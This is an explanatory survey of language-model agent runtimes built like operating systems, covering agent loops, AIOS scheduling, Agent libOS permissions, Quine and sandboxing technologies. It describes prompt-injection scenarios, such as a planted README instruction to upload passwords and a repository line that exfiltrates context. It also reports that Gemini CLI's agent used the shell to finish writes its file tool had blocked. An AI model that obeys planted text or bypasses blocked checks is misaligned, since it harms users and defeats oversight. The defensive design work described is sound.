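# Language-model agent runtimes built like operating systems: sandboxing, scheduling and memory tiers

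## What an agent runtime does and why it resembles an operating system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a command or retain earlier conversations. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The agent runtime, which developers also call the harness, is the conventional software around the model that builds its input, carries out its tool calls and keeps the state that must persist between steps. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI each contain a runtime, as does OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works across its owner's files, email and calendar.

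An operating system does similar work for ordinary programs. It starts them, divides the machine's resources among them and controls which files each can access. Since 2023, many researchers have used its vocabulary to describe or redesign agent runtimes. They disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to which part of an operating system. This matters because an operating system trusts some of its parts completely and others not at all.

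### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) presents the runtime's loop as a short algorithm for OpenClaw-style assistants. The runtime waits for an event, such as a user message, a call from another web service or a timer going off. It then fetches the session history, any stored notes that look relevant and the descriptions of the available tools, and assembles them into a system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. The event becomes the user prompt. The runtime sends both prompts to the model as a message list and appends the model's output to that list. If the output contains a tool call (a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments), the runtime runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole list to the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete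 or the runtime reaches a cap on the number of steps.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account from inside OpenAI, gives an example of a small task in a deployed runtime. A user asks Codex CLI to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.md file. Codex starts the model's input with the definitions of its tools (one runs shell commands, another searches the web), general instructions, a description of what the shell may read and write, and the name of the current directory, followed by the user's request. The model first outputs some reasoning and a tool call to run `cat README.md`, the Unix command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the call and the file's text to the input. On the second pass, the model can use that text to output a call that edits the file, which Codex runs in the same way. Eventually the model outputs a message that it has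 added the diagram, with no tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

The model only wrote requests, and Codex acted on them, including any that involved files. The model also retains no memory between calls, so it relies on Codex to send the entire conversation each time.

### Tokens, context and caches

A model reads and writes tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each one lengthens the conversation, so a long task can fill the window. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing its list of items with a shorter one.

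Resending everything would also be slow if the model could not reuse earlier work. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token that it needs again for every later token, and the KV cache stores them. Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens. Over 100 steps, a model without a cache processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens, while a model that reuses its earlier work processes only the 100,000 new ones, though it still has to compare each new token with the stored ones. Reuse across calls works only if the new input begins with exactly the old input, so the runtime has to avoid changing earlier text. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex lost the cache because it listed its external tools in an inconsistent order. For the same reason, when a user changes the agent's permissions mid-conversation, Codex appends a message about the change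 and leaves the earlier one alone.

The model receives all its information about the task in this one list, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction. If somebody had planted an instruction in README.md to upload the user's passwords, Codex would have added it to the list with the rest of the file. Labels in the list indicate how much weight the model should give each item, but they are also input, and the model may not act on them correctly.

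### Ideas from operating systems

A process is a running program together with its memory and open files. Two copies of the same editor are two processes, and one can crash without harming the other.

The kernel is the central program of an operating system, the one with full control of the machine. According to Harvard's course notes, its purpose is to serve the needs of processes as a whole, and much of a modern kernel's code exists for protection, so that no process can break the rules for sharing.

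The hardware supports that protection with privilege levels. Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook account, *Mechanism*, describes applications running in user mode, without full access to the hardware, and the operating system running in kernel mode, with full access. On Intel-compatible processors, user mode is ring 3 and kernel mode is ring 0.

A process in user mode must therefore use a system call to request a file or a network connection from the kernel. Most systems offer a few hundred of these calls. Each call switches the processor into kernel mode, the kernel grants or refuses the request, and the processor returns to user mode before the program continues.

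The scheduler is the part of the kernel that picks which process runs next. It switches among processes many times a second, so a few processor cores can serve hundreds of them.

Virtual memory gives each process the illusion of a private memory larger than the machine's physical memory. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole analogy, explains that the operating system divides memory into pages, typically of 4 KB, and keeps some of them on disk. When a process needs a page that is not in memory, the operating system loads it and lets the process continue. Moving pages between memory and disk in this way is called paging.

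Most of this applies directly to the agent loop. A model must use a tool call to read a file, as a process must use a system call. The context window is small and fast, while files are large and slow, so something has to move text between them. MemGPT, a 2023 research system, explicitly modeled this on virtual memory. Several agents that share one model need a scheduler. Privilege levels are the exception, because nothing in the loop described so far distinguishes a request that follows from what the user wants from one that follows from an instruction planted in a file.

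### What a long life adds

The loop above ends when the user gets an answer, but a long-lived agent continues past that point. It writes notes that later sessions load. It runs on a schedule, so some of its events come from a clock, with no one waiting for the reply. It starts background jobs that outlast the tool calls that launched them. It also resumes old sessions, perhaps days later, from whatever record the runtime kept.

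Functions like those of an operating system are now ordinary features of agent products. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, checked Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT, for thirteen such functions. Every system documented every function at least in part. All five had persistent memory, while scheduled runs and resumable sessions were each partial or off by default in two systems.

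Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long tasks. The service's first version put the session's record, the harness and the agent's working environment into a single container (an isolated environment for running programs), so if the container failed, the session was lost. The redesign keeps an append-only log of the session outside the harness, so that when a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. Anthropic compares this design to operating systems, whose abstractions, such as the process and the file, outlasted the hardware they were invented for. It likewise wants the interfaces between session, harness and sandbox to stay stable while it replaces what runs behind them, including the harness, which can become outdated as models improve.

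### Three claims that share the metaphor

The comparison can mean at least three different things, and a reader who doesn't distinguish them will overestimate how much the sources agree.

The oldest claim is that the model is the kernel. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called language models "the kernel process of a new Operating System", and Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in detail in *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps*. In their account, the context window is memory, external storage is the file system, tools are devices and libraries, and agents are the applications that run on top. They compare the model to a kernel because it interprets a request, breaks it into parts, chooses tools and combines the results, which is a fair description of a coordinator. But they also say that a kernel generally has complete control over everything in the system, and they list enforcing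 security among its duties. They don't describe the model doing this, and they discuss security mainly as a future direction.

A second claim is that agents need a new operating system beneath them. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the previous paper, argues that existing frameworks give each agent direct access to models and tools, so one agent can flood a model with requests while the others wait. AIOS puts a kernel between the agents and these resources. The kernel is now a conventional program instead of the model, and it treats each model as a "core", like a core of a CPU. Lin and colleagues later miss this change and list AIOS among the systems that treat the model as a kernel. *AgentKernel* (2026) continues this line of work with an emphasis on security, and argues for services that an agent cannot bypass.

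This layer may not have to be new. *Quine* (2026) points out that frameworks that manage agents as objects inside one application end up rebuilding scheduling and message passing, which the host's kernel already provides in mature form. It proposes running each agent as an ordinary process under POSIX, the standard interface of Unix-like systems. The paper does not settle when a process stops being expressive enough for what agents do.

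Li, Huang and colleagues make the third claim, that a deployed agent already occupies the position of an operating system. They propose no new layer, and they give three criteria.

1. *Resource multiplexing.* The agent shares the host's processes, files, network connections and memory among concurrent activities, such as the main task, sub-agents (helper agents it has started) and background jobs.
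2. *Mediated access.* Those activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, namely the tool call.
3. *Persistent state.* The agent keeps memory, configuration or schedules that outlive a session and shape later ones.

A chatbot meets none of these. A tool-using model that keeps no state meets only the second, and a modern coding agent meets all three. "Agent" here means the model and runtime together, but the runtime does the multiplexing and mediating.

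The second criterion, "only through a fixed interface", is the doubtful one, because it holds for a model's requests but not for their effects. When a model requests a shell command, the runtime receives the request, but the command then calls the host's kernel directly and the runtime's file checks no longer apply. In experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues, the agent in Gemini CLI used the shell to complete file writes that the file tool had just blocked. Li and colleagues would probably accept this objection, since they argue that agents acquired an operating system's functions without its protections. Of the 116 textbook mechanisms they looked for, they found 65 missing.

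### Which part is the model?

Later papers describe the model's role in other ways. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "Probabilistic Processing Unit" that may only propose actions to a rule-based kernel. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) had used "Probabilistic CPU" for much the same arrangement. *Architecting AgentOS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "Reasoning Kernel" and then describes that kernel as the central processing unit.

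| Source | The model is | The manager is | What this implies about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | the kernel | the model itself | The model has full control and nothing stands above it |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | a kernel and a CPU at once | an operating-system layer around the model | Unsettled |
| Mei and colleagues | a processor core | the AIOS kernel | The model is a resource to share out; access checks apply to the agents that use it |
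| Lin and colleagues | a CPU | the agent runtime | The model computes, and a deterministic layer decides what should run |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | the processor, with its context | the software around it | Nobody can rely on the output, so checks belong outside the model |
| Wen and colleagues | an unprivileged processor | a rule-based kernel | Every output is a proposal that needs validation |
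| Pirch and colleagues | an untrusted user | the agent runtime | The runtime must mediate every action |

If the model is the kernel, everything else in the system has to trust it, and a successful prompt injection means that the kernel is following instructions from a source such as a web page. Wen and colleagues call it a category error to give an opaque and unpredictable component the authority of a secure kernel. The agent loop supports their view in at least one respect, since the runtime opens the file and is also where a refusal could take effect.

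The language model is most often compared to a processor, but this comparison leaves open which mode the model's output runs in. A textbook chapter, *The Kernel Abstraction*, observes that the same processor is completely trustworthy when it runs the kernel and completely untrusted when it runs an application. The hardware tracks which mode it is in, but a language model has no such switch, so the user's request and the planted line in README.md go through the same computation. Li, Huang and colleagues find that the output of today's agents runs in ring 0 by default, meaning with the full authority of the human user. In Wen and colleagues' design, the model never has privileges.

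The comparison by Pirch and colleagues is clearest on trust, because operating systems have always assumed that a user may be careless or hostile. It is imperfect, though, because a user of a shared computer has an account with its own permissions, while an agent usually runs under the account of the person it works for. The kernel therefore cannot distinguish the agent from that person. *Agent libOS* (2026), a research runtime, does not assign the model a role. It assumes that an attacker may control the model's output and does not rely on that output to enforce any policy. It does not claim to stop hostile text from changing the model's plans.

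There is some evidence that this suspicion improves safety. Wen and colleagues ran two public sets of injection attacks and unsafe tasks against OpenClaw and a smaller assistant, NanoBot. The products' own guardrails stopped fewer than 9% of unsafe operations with each of the three models tested. Wen and colleagues' kernel stopped between 76% and 95%, and on NanoBot it wrongly blocked fewer than 6% of harmless operations. These figures come from the kernel's designers, and the guardrail tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. A newer model might well resist more of the attacks, but the runtime would be no better at blocking the unsafe operations that the model still attempted.

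## A kernel for agents: processes, system calls and queues

When many agents share one model, each prompt has to fit into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. In the frameworks that Mei and colleagues set out to improve, a prompt that arrives when this memory is full fails, and the agent retries until it succeeds. Their AIOS kernel queues the requests instead and also provides shared services for memory, storage, tools and permissions. Lin and colleagues call AIOS an early prototype of an operating system for agents. Some later designs build on it, while others reject its approach.

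### How AIOS handles a request

The AIOS kernel runs on top of the host's operating system and depends on it for access to hardware. Agents send it three kinds of query: to chat with the model, to use a tool or to work on a file. AIOS breaks each query into system calls, which here means requests to the AIOS kernel and not to the host's. An agent that is looking for a hotel might cause this sequence:

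1. `mem_read` fetches the earlier conversation.
2. `llm_generate` sends the prompt to the model, which outputs a request for a hotel search.
3. `tool_run` performs the search.
4. `mem_write` stores the result for the next step.

Each system call runs in its own thread, a separately scheduled strand of execution within a process. The scheduler holds queues for the model, memory, storage and tools, and each module takes work from its own queue, so one agent can read a file while another waits for the model. Developers who use a framework such as AutoGen or MetaGPT can keep their agents' code, because an adapter redirects the framework's model and tool functions to AIOS.

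The scheduler can order its queues in two ways. First-in-first-out (FIFO) takes requests in the order they arrive and finishes each before starting the next. Round robin gives each request a fixed slice of time in turn, then cycles back to any that are unfinished.

Round robin only works if AIOS can stop a model partway through an answer and resume it later. For hosted models that return only text, AIOS saves the text generated so far and has the model continue from there. For models whose internal scores it can read, AIOS saves the candidate continuations still in the search. If the time slice runs out before the model produces its first token, AIOS saves the KV cache computed from the prompt. For two models, Mei and colleagues compared the final outputs with and without interruptions, and both of their text-similarity measures gave the maximum score of 1.0.

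### Memory, tools and permissions in AIOS

In AIOS, an agent's memory is its history of conversation and tool results. Each agent gets a block of RAM small enough that a prompt built from the whole block fits in the model's context window. When the block is more than 80% full (an adjustable limit), AIOS moves the least recently used items to disk and reads them from there if the agent requests them later.

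The tool manager keeps a table of how many copies of each tool are running. Some tools limit how many users they can serve at once, so the manager checks the table before starting a call. If the tool is at its limit, the manager skips to the next request in the queue that it can run. It also checks a call's parameters before running the call.

Each agent in AIOS has a privilege group, and other agents can read its history or tool logs only if they belong to that group. AIOS also asks the user to confirm irreversible operations, such as deleting a file.

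The code in Mei and colleagues' appendix is simpler than this description and sometimes behaves differently. Its memory manager counts all agents' items against one limit, then evicts items from whichever agent is writing, so an agent with a short history could have items moved to disk because other agents had filled the total. The tool table records only that a tool is running, with no usage limits. The access check receives both agents' identities but looks up only the requesting agent, so it ignores whose data is being requested. These may be slips in an illustrative listing, but none of the experiments tested access control, so they would not have exposed a fault in it.

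### Is AIOS 2.1 times faster?

Mei and colleagues ran their timing tests on a single Nvidia A5000 GPU with 24 GB of memory. Up to 250 agents ran at once and shared one small open model, which could process only one request at a time. In the most detailed test, agents built with ReAct, a framework that alternates reasoning with tool calls, used Llama 3.1 8B to solve the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. The figures are in minutes.

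| | Total time | Average wait | 90th-percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| AIOS, FIFO | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| AIOS, round robin | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

An agent's wait is the time between submitting a query and receiving the full response. Round robin beats FIFO only on the 90th-percentile wait, the value that 90% of waits fall below. It can't reduce the total time, because the model does the same work under either rule and round robin adds time for saving and restoring state.

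Round robin's effect on waits depends on the mix of requests. If a ten-second request arrives just before nine one-second requests, the last short request finishes after 19 seconds under FIFO. With one-second slices, all nine short requests finish within 10 seconds and the long one takes 19. But if two five-second requests arrive together, FIFO finishes them after 5 and 10 seconds, while round robin finishes them after 9 and 10. Slicing helps requests stuck behind a long one and delays some that would otherwise have finished early. In the HumanEval test, these effects seem to have roughly canceled out in the average, with the time spent switching leaving round robin slightly behind. The 90th percentile depends on requests near the end of the queue, which are the ones slicing helps.

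The 2.1 figure in the paper's abstract comes from agents built with Reflexion, a framework in which agents review their own mistakes. The ReAct test gives nearly the same ratio, 2.05 (152.1 ÷ 74.2).

Almost all of this gain probably comes from eliminating time wasted in the baseline. Mei and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding attempts to load prompts that don't fit on the GPU. AIOS could not have made generation faster, since both setups used the same GPU and a model that took one request at a time. It also didn't need interruption and restoration, because plain FIFO was the fastest option. If both setups needed about 74 minutes of useful work, then roughly half of the baseline's 152 minutes went to failed attempts and the delays they caused. This is approximate because AIOS also restructures the prompts. Running the same agents with a simple lock that admits one request at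 a time would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include this control. Such a lock might well have come close to AIOS's time.

There is little reason to expect the same factor with a modern serving engine, the software that runs a model for many clients at once. Engines such as vLLM keep their own queue and process many requests together, so agents that call one don't go through the memory errors and retries that AIOS removed. AIOS can use vLLM as a backend, but Mei and colleagues report no comparison with agents that call vLLM directly. They also left provider-hosted models out of their timing tests to avoid network variation, and a provider has to manage its own GPU memory anyway.

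Mei and colleagues also raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000. Total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents when they ran on AIOS, and faster when they didn't. Any queue in front of a single server would produce proportional growth, so this result is further evidence for having a queue but little evidence about the other modules.

On four benchmarks of task success, AIOS left the scores of GPT-4o-mini agents unchanged or raised them by at most 2.8 percentage points. Mei and colleagues attribute the gains on coding tasks to the more structured prompts that AIOS adds, and the gains on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, to checking tool parameters and preventing tool conflicts. A framework could add the prompts and the parameter checks without a kernel.

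### Agent libOS: permissions that stay put while the agent changes

*Agent libOS* addresses a different problem, agents that can change themselves. Such an agent can load skills (packages of instructions and tools), write new tools while it runs and start child agents. Many runtimes let the model use any tool it can see, so an agent that acquires a tool also gets permission to use it. An attacker could exploit this by planting a line in a repository that tells the agent to activate a "debugging" skill, generate a tool and send its context to an outside address.

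A library operating system supplies an operating system's services as a library within the application, above some lower protected layer. Agent libOS applies this idea to agents. It runs inside an ordinary Python process and represents each agent as an AgentProcess, a persistent record that can outlast any single conversation. The record includes:

- an identity, a lifecycle status and a working directory;
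- the tools and skills the agent can currently use;
- its capability tokens, each an unforgeable permission to perform a stated operation on a stated resource;
- a task ceiling, which limits what the agent may do in the current task even if its tokens allow more;
- budgets for things such as model calls, processor time and bytes written;
- a message queue and a list of child processes.

Loading a skill or writing a tool changes the second item only. Agent libOS admits an operation *r* by process *p* when every one of six conditions holds:

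admit(*p*, *r*) = live(*p*) ∧ token(*p*, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*p*, *r*) ∧ approval(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ primitive(*r*)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The process must be running, hold a matching token, stay under its task ceiling, satisfy a fixed policy or get a human's approval, and have enough budget left. Finally, the operation must go through a recognized primitive, the low-level function that touches the resource. No condition can substitute for another, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing token.

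Every token also records who issued it and which processes it passed through. A parent can give a child the same permission or a narrower one. If a parent that can read and write a source folder gives its child only read access to the tests, that child can't give write access to a child of its own. Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't bring back tokens revoked since it was saved.

Resources have types, such as a file path, a Git operation or a method on a remote server, and an agent's notes and results are typed resources too. Agent libOS stores these notes and results as versioned objects in a separate namespace for each process. It gives the creator access to each new object and requires a token from everyone else. Data carries labels for its sensitivity and trustworthiness, and combined data takes the highest sensitivity and lowest trust of its parts. The runtime compares these labels with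 the recipient's clearance before sending anything out, so an agent with permission to push code to a remote repository still can't push a secret there.

The checks sit in the primitives because a tool can have several routes to the same resource. For example, a wrapper around the `git` command might block a dangerous option, but Git can also run code through hooks, filters and settings in the repository. Agent libOS gives the model a fixed set of typed Git operations and doesn't accept arbitrary arguments. Tools that the agent writes have one entry point into the runtime, which leads to the same primitives as the built-in tools.

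The main evaluation used 33 scripted tasks and no model. The full runtime completed all 33 safely, and none of the 119 effects it carried out was unauthorized. Two simple wrappers, one that called tools directly and one that asked for confirmation, each passed the safety check on 13 tasks. The paper's author deliberately built both as weak comparisons.

The paper also reports tests with individual protections removed. Two unauthorized effects got through without separate namespaces, and one got through without the rule that narrows a child's permissions. None got through when the approval step inside the primitives was removed. These tasks therefore provide no evidence that the approval step improves safety, though they don't prove that it is useless.

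With a real model, Agent libOS completed all 12 longer workflows safely and correctly. Some contained planted instructions, such as one in a customer's message in a refund task. In another 30 runs, the runtime either showed the model every tool at once or loaded skills on demand, and each method produced 13 fully correct runs out of 15. Loading on demand cut the average prompt tokens per run from about 104,000 to 71,000 but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6. All of these runs used one model configuration, and the paper makes no claim about how much the runtime slows an agent down.

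The paper states that Agent libOS is not a kernel-grade sandbox. If the agent is allowed to start a native program, that program can use the full authority of the host account, and no primitive monitors what it does next. The paper recommends containers or small virtual machines for stronger isolation.

### Quine: each agent as a Unix process

*Quine* goes further in using what exists, since each of its agents is an ordinary POSIX process. The kernel assigns each agent its process ID. The task arrives as the command's argument and the material to work on arrives through standard input. The agent writes its result to standard output and problems to standard error, then exits with 0 for success or another number for failure. An agent can therefore take the place of an ordinary command:

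`cat server.log | ./quine "Extract lines indicating auth failures" | sort | uniq -c`

The first command reads a log, the agent picks out the failed logins, and two standard utilities sort and count them. The shell connects these steps without a framework.

The model itself usually runs elsewhere, behind a provider's interface. Locally, Quine runs a program of about 3,100 lines, plus 2,600 for connecting to different providers. It offers the model four tools:

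- `sh` runs a shell command.
- `fork` starts child agents, each with its own task and context window.
- `exec` replaces the agent with a fresh copy of itself.
- `exit` ends the process with a status code.

On Unix, `exec` replaces the program inside a process but keeps the process ID, environment variables and open files. Quine uses it when an agent's context window is nearly full. The agent writes its progress into environment variables or a file, calls `exec` and begins the same task again with an empty context. Its input stream stays open, so it can continue reading from where it stopped.

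Quine reports exploratory runs rather than performance benchmarks. In one, an agent had to search 1,000 files for one with unusual content in only eight turns. It started 10 children, some of which started children of their own, for a total of 36 agents on three levels. In another set of runs, agents had to find a particular passage in conversations of 4,000 to 279,000 tokens. Loading the whole conversation at once failed on five of eight samples, while reading it as a stream and renewing with `exec` succeeded on all eight. A run on 178,000 tokens took nine renewals. The comparison changed both how the agent read and how it renewed itself, so it can't isolate the effect of `exec`.

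Running agents in separate processes protects each agent's memory from the others, but the processes share a file system by default. One agent can overwrite another's files unless someone sets up further restrictions for the host's kernel to enforce.

The paper also identifies two needs that POSIX does not meet. Agents may need views of the computer organized by relevance to their task, but POSIX can organize views only by permission. Agents may also need to undo a failed attempt's changes while keeping what they learned from it, which Unix offers no direct way to do.

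### Where should the agent kernel sit?

None of these designs tries to replace the host's kernel. They disagree about how much to put on top of it.

The argument for a new kernel is that existing systems don't manage what agents use. *AgentKernel* says agents operate in an "infrastructural vacuum", with no operating system designed to mediate between models and powerful tools. *AgentOS* (2026), which builds on AIOS, places an "Agent Kernel" above the host's kernel to interpret what users want and divide context windows, token budgets and rate limits among agents.

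*Quine* objects that systems of this kind use operating-system terms without providing an operating system's guarantees. Their agents are typically objects or threads within one process, so the boundary between two agents exists only in software. The printed AIOS code partly fits this description, since it runs system calls as threads. The AIOS kernel also runs in user mode, so it lacks a real kernel's hardware protection. In this respect AIOS is closer to Agent libOS than the words "kernel" and "library" suggest.

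In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a control plane, a layer that tracks agents' identities, goals and permissions and decides whether to allow each action, while the host's kernel continues to manage the hardware. They describe four ways to build it: as ordinary programs, as extensions to the operating system, as a service across a cluster of machines, or as a layer that gradually takes over some of the operating system's higher-level work. Ordinary programs are the easiest to adopt but also the easiest to bypass. Extensions to the operating system are harder to bypass, but they make the kernel more complex and give attackers more targets.

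| Design | What manages the agents | What an agent is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOS (Mei and colleagues) | A shared service above the host's kernel | A client of that service | Timing tests with up to 2,000 agents |
| *Agent libOS* | A library in a Python process | A persistent record with tokens and budgets | 33 scripted tasks and 42 runs with a model |
| *Quine* | The host's kernel and a small runtime in each process | An operating-system process | Exploratory runs |
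| Sharma and Shah | A control plane above the host's kernel | An identity that can outlive a process | A reference design |

Nobody has compared these designs on the same tasks, but much of the dispute depends on which resource is scarce. If the problem is keeping one agent's crash from harming another, *Quine*'s argument is stronger, because the host's kernel already does this well.

It does less well at sharing a model. Sharma and Shah point out that an agent can use a lot of a model's time while looking idle to the operating system. A Quine agent waiting for a remote model uses almost no processor time, so lowering its CPU priority would barely affect how many tokens it uses. Quine limits each agent's turns and context in its own runtime, and leaves rate limiting and load balancing to the model's side. A provider could decide which of 36 agents gets the next model call, but it wouldn't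 necessarily know which agent's work was urgent.

The host kernel's permissions can stop a process from opening a file or a network connection, but they can't limit an agent to refunding one particular order or acting on a user's behalf for a single task. Agent libOS and the control plane can express such limits, but can enforce them only on actions that pass through their own checks. Sharma and Shah therefore want operating-system and network controls to block every other route.

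## Sandboxes around tool execution

The checks in AIOS and *Agent libOS* do not control a shell command once it is running, so a sandbox has to contain it. The sandbox enforces limits on which files, processes and network addresses the command can reach while it runs. These limits are the same whether the model requested the command by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

### The path of one command

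Suppose a coding agent requests `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project depends on. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, so the command may execute code that nobody involved has read.

1. The runtime compares the command's text with its permission rules and may ask the user for approval.
2. The runtime starts a shell as a new process, and the shell starts npm.
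3. npm and the package scripts make system calls to read files, contact the package registry, write to disk and start further programs.
4. The host's kernel carries out each call.

Namespaces take effect at step 2, because they change what the new process can see. Filters check the system calls at step 3. gVisor handles those calls in a separate program before anything reaches the host's kernel, and a virtual machine gives npm its own kernel. WebAssembly requires a program compiled to the WebAssembly format.

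### Namespaces and containers

A namespace gives a process its own version of something that Linux normally shares among all processes, such as the process list, the file system or the network. Codex uses bubblewrap, a tool that sets up namespaces for a single command. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), bubblewrap makes the entire file system read-only, then adds write access to the workspace. It also hides other processes and kills the command if Codex exits. In the strictest network mode, the command has no connection, so `npm install` would fail at its first download.

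A container, such as one run by Docker, combines namespaces with a packaged set of files called an image. It still uses the host's kernel. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box* that containers on the same host therefore share any kernel bug. A user has to trust the whole kernel and the software that sets up the container.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, timed a trivial command on a workstation. It took roughly 260 milliseconds in Docker, about 44 times as long as the roughly 6 milliseconds it took in their own sandbox. In their tests, the Redis database handled about 76% as many requests per second in Docker as with no sandbox.

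An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a fresh container, would spend about 8 seconds of that minute on start-up. But a runtime can keep one container open for a whole session and start it only once. Fast start-up therefore matters most when each command needs a clean environment or its own policy.

Programs that create containers often fail inside this kind of sandbox. Anthropic lists `docker` as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, which uses bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap itself has trouble starting inside an unprivileged container, and the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops it from creating the namespaces it needs.

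### System-call and file-access filters

Linux has two filters that a program can apply without administrator rights. Seccomp allows or refuses system calls by their type and simple numeric arguments. Landlock restricts access to file paths, TCP ports and some channels between processes. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be fixed in advance, so most calls run at full speed.

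Some decisions depend on values known only at run time, such as the address a program tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself from that copy. This prevents a race condition in which the program could get a permitted address approved, then change it in memory before the kernel read it again.

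Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to start-up and had no measurable effect on Redis's throughput. Routing network messages through the supervisor increased the time for a local round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Python, make, Node and pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

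Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks to test whether Sandlock allowed and denied the right operations, and it passed them all. These checks confirm that the rules take effect, but none involved an attacker trying to escape. Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and its designers exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. They recommend a lightweight virtual machine for running hostile code from several customers on one host.

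On macOS, both Codex and Claude Code rely on Seatbelt, a policy system inside Apple's kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for Macs, describes containers as weaker than small virtual machines. It leaves the comparison between Seatbelt and virtual machines to a separate study, because the result depends on the kind of attack.

### A kernel in user space: gVisor

gVisor puts a program called Sentry between a container and the host. Sentry implements much of what a Linux kernel does, but it runs in user mode as an ordinary program. When npm opens a file, Sentry receives the system call, decides what to do and makes a narrower set of requests to the host. An attacker would normally have to compromise Sentry first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that Sentry can still reach.

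The extra layer slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, puts the overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new TCP connection and 20 to 40% for sequential file reads. It describes this as acceptable because each model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds and does not wait for file operations.

That reasoning suits an agent that mostly reads records and calls services. A coding agent may spend minutes installing packages or running tests, and the next model call has to wait for the result. If a build spent 60 seconds on sequential reads, gVisor would add 12 to 24 seconds. Build tools that rely on unusual details of Linux system calls may also fail, because Sentry has to reproduce every detail they use.

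### Small virtual machines: Firecracker

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for Lambda, runs microVMs, which have only a few simulated devices so that they start quickly and expose less code to attack. If a package script exploits a bug in the guest kernel, it controls the guest but still has to break out of Firecracker to reach the host. The user has to trust Firecracker, the processor's virtualization features and the host-kernel code that manages them.

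Ghosh's open-source Tracekit Box starts a Firecracker virtual machine for each agent job and gives it no network card. He reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Commands, connections and file changes pass through a direct channel to a program on the host, which sends them to a separate signing service for approval and recording.

The main inconvenience of microVMs is moving files. Tracekit Box copies the project onto a virtual disk, collects the agent's changes as a patch and then applies the patch to the real project. The host must also support hardware virtualization, which some cloud machines don't offer. But a microVM can run software that fails in lighter sandboxes. For example, Anthropic notes that each microVM in Docker's product, Docker Sandboxes, has a private copy of the Docker service.

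### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for a simplified virtual processor. A program compiled to it can use only the block of memory its engine sets aside and can call only the functions the surrounding application provides. If the application provides no function for opening files, the program cannot open any.

A WebAssembly engine runs as an ordinary program on the host's kernel, so the user has to trust the engine and each function that the application exposes. WebAssembly works well for a small, self-contained tool, such as a file converter. `npm install` is a poor fit because npm expects a full operating system and starts other programs, which WebAssembly's standard system interface does not support. Existing native tools also need recompiling.

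The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, who measured only Docker and Sandlock. They list the other times without describing a test, and they give no time for WebAssembly.

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What the user must trust | Start-up | Cost while running | Likely to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces (bubblewrap) | Kernel | Kernel and setup tool | About 30 ms | No figure | Docker and nested sandboxes |
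| Container (Docker) | Kernel | Kernel and container software | About 260 ms, measured | Redis at 76% of normal throughput | Nested containers |
| Filters (Sandlock) | Kernel | Kernel and supervisor | About 6 ms, measured | None measurable on Redis; 35 µs per supervised round trip | Tools that need paths or calls outside the policy |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Part of the kernel, through Sentry | Sentry and the kernel code it uses | About 200 ms | 20–40% on sequential reads | Tools that rely on unusual system calls |
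| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware and virtualization code | Firecracker, that code and the processor | About 100 ms | No figure | Hosts without virtualization; direct file sharing |
| WebAssembly | Kernel, through the engine | Engine and exposed functions | No figure | No figure | Most existing command-line tools |

### The file view

Any of these technologies can enforce a bad policy. If a microVM has write access to a project and an open network connection, a malicious package can still alter the project's code and send it to an outside server.

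Most coding agents restrict writing files more tightly than reading them. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands write to the working directory and a temporary directory, but they can read nearly the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. Codex's Linux sandbox also allows broad reading when it mounts the whole file system read-only. Broad read access lets commands use compilers and libraries wherever they are on the machine.

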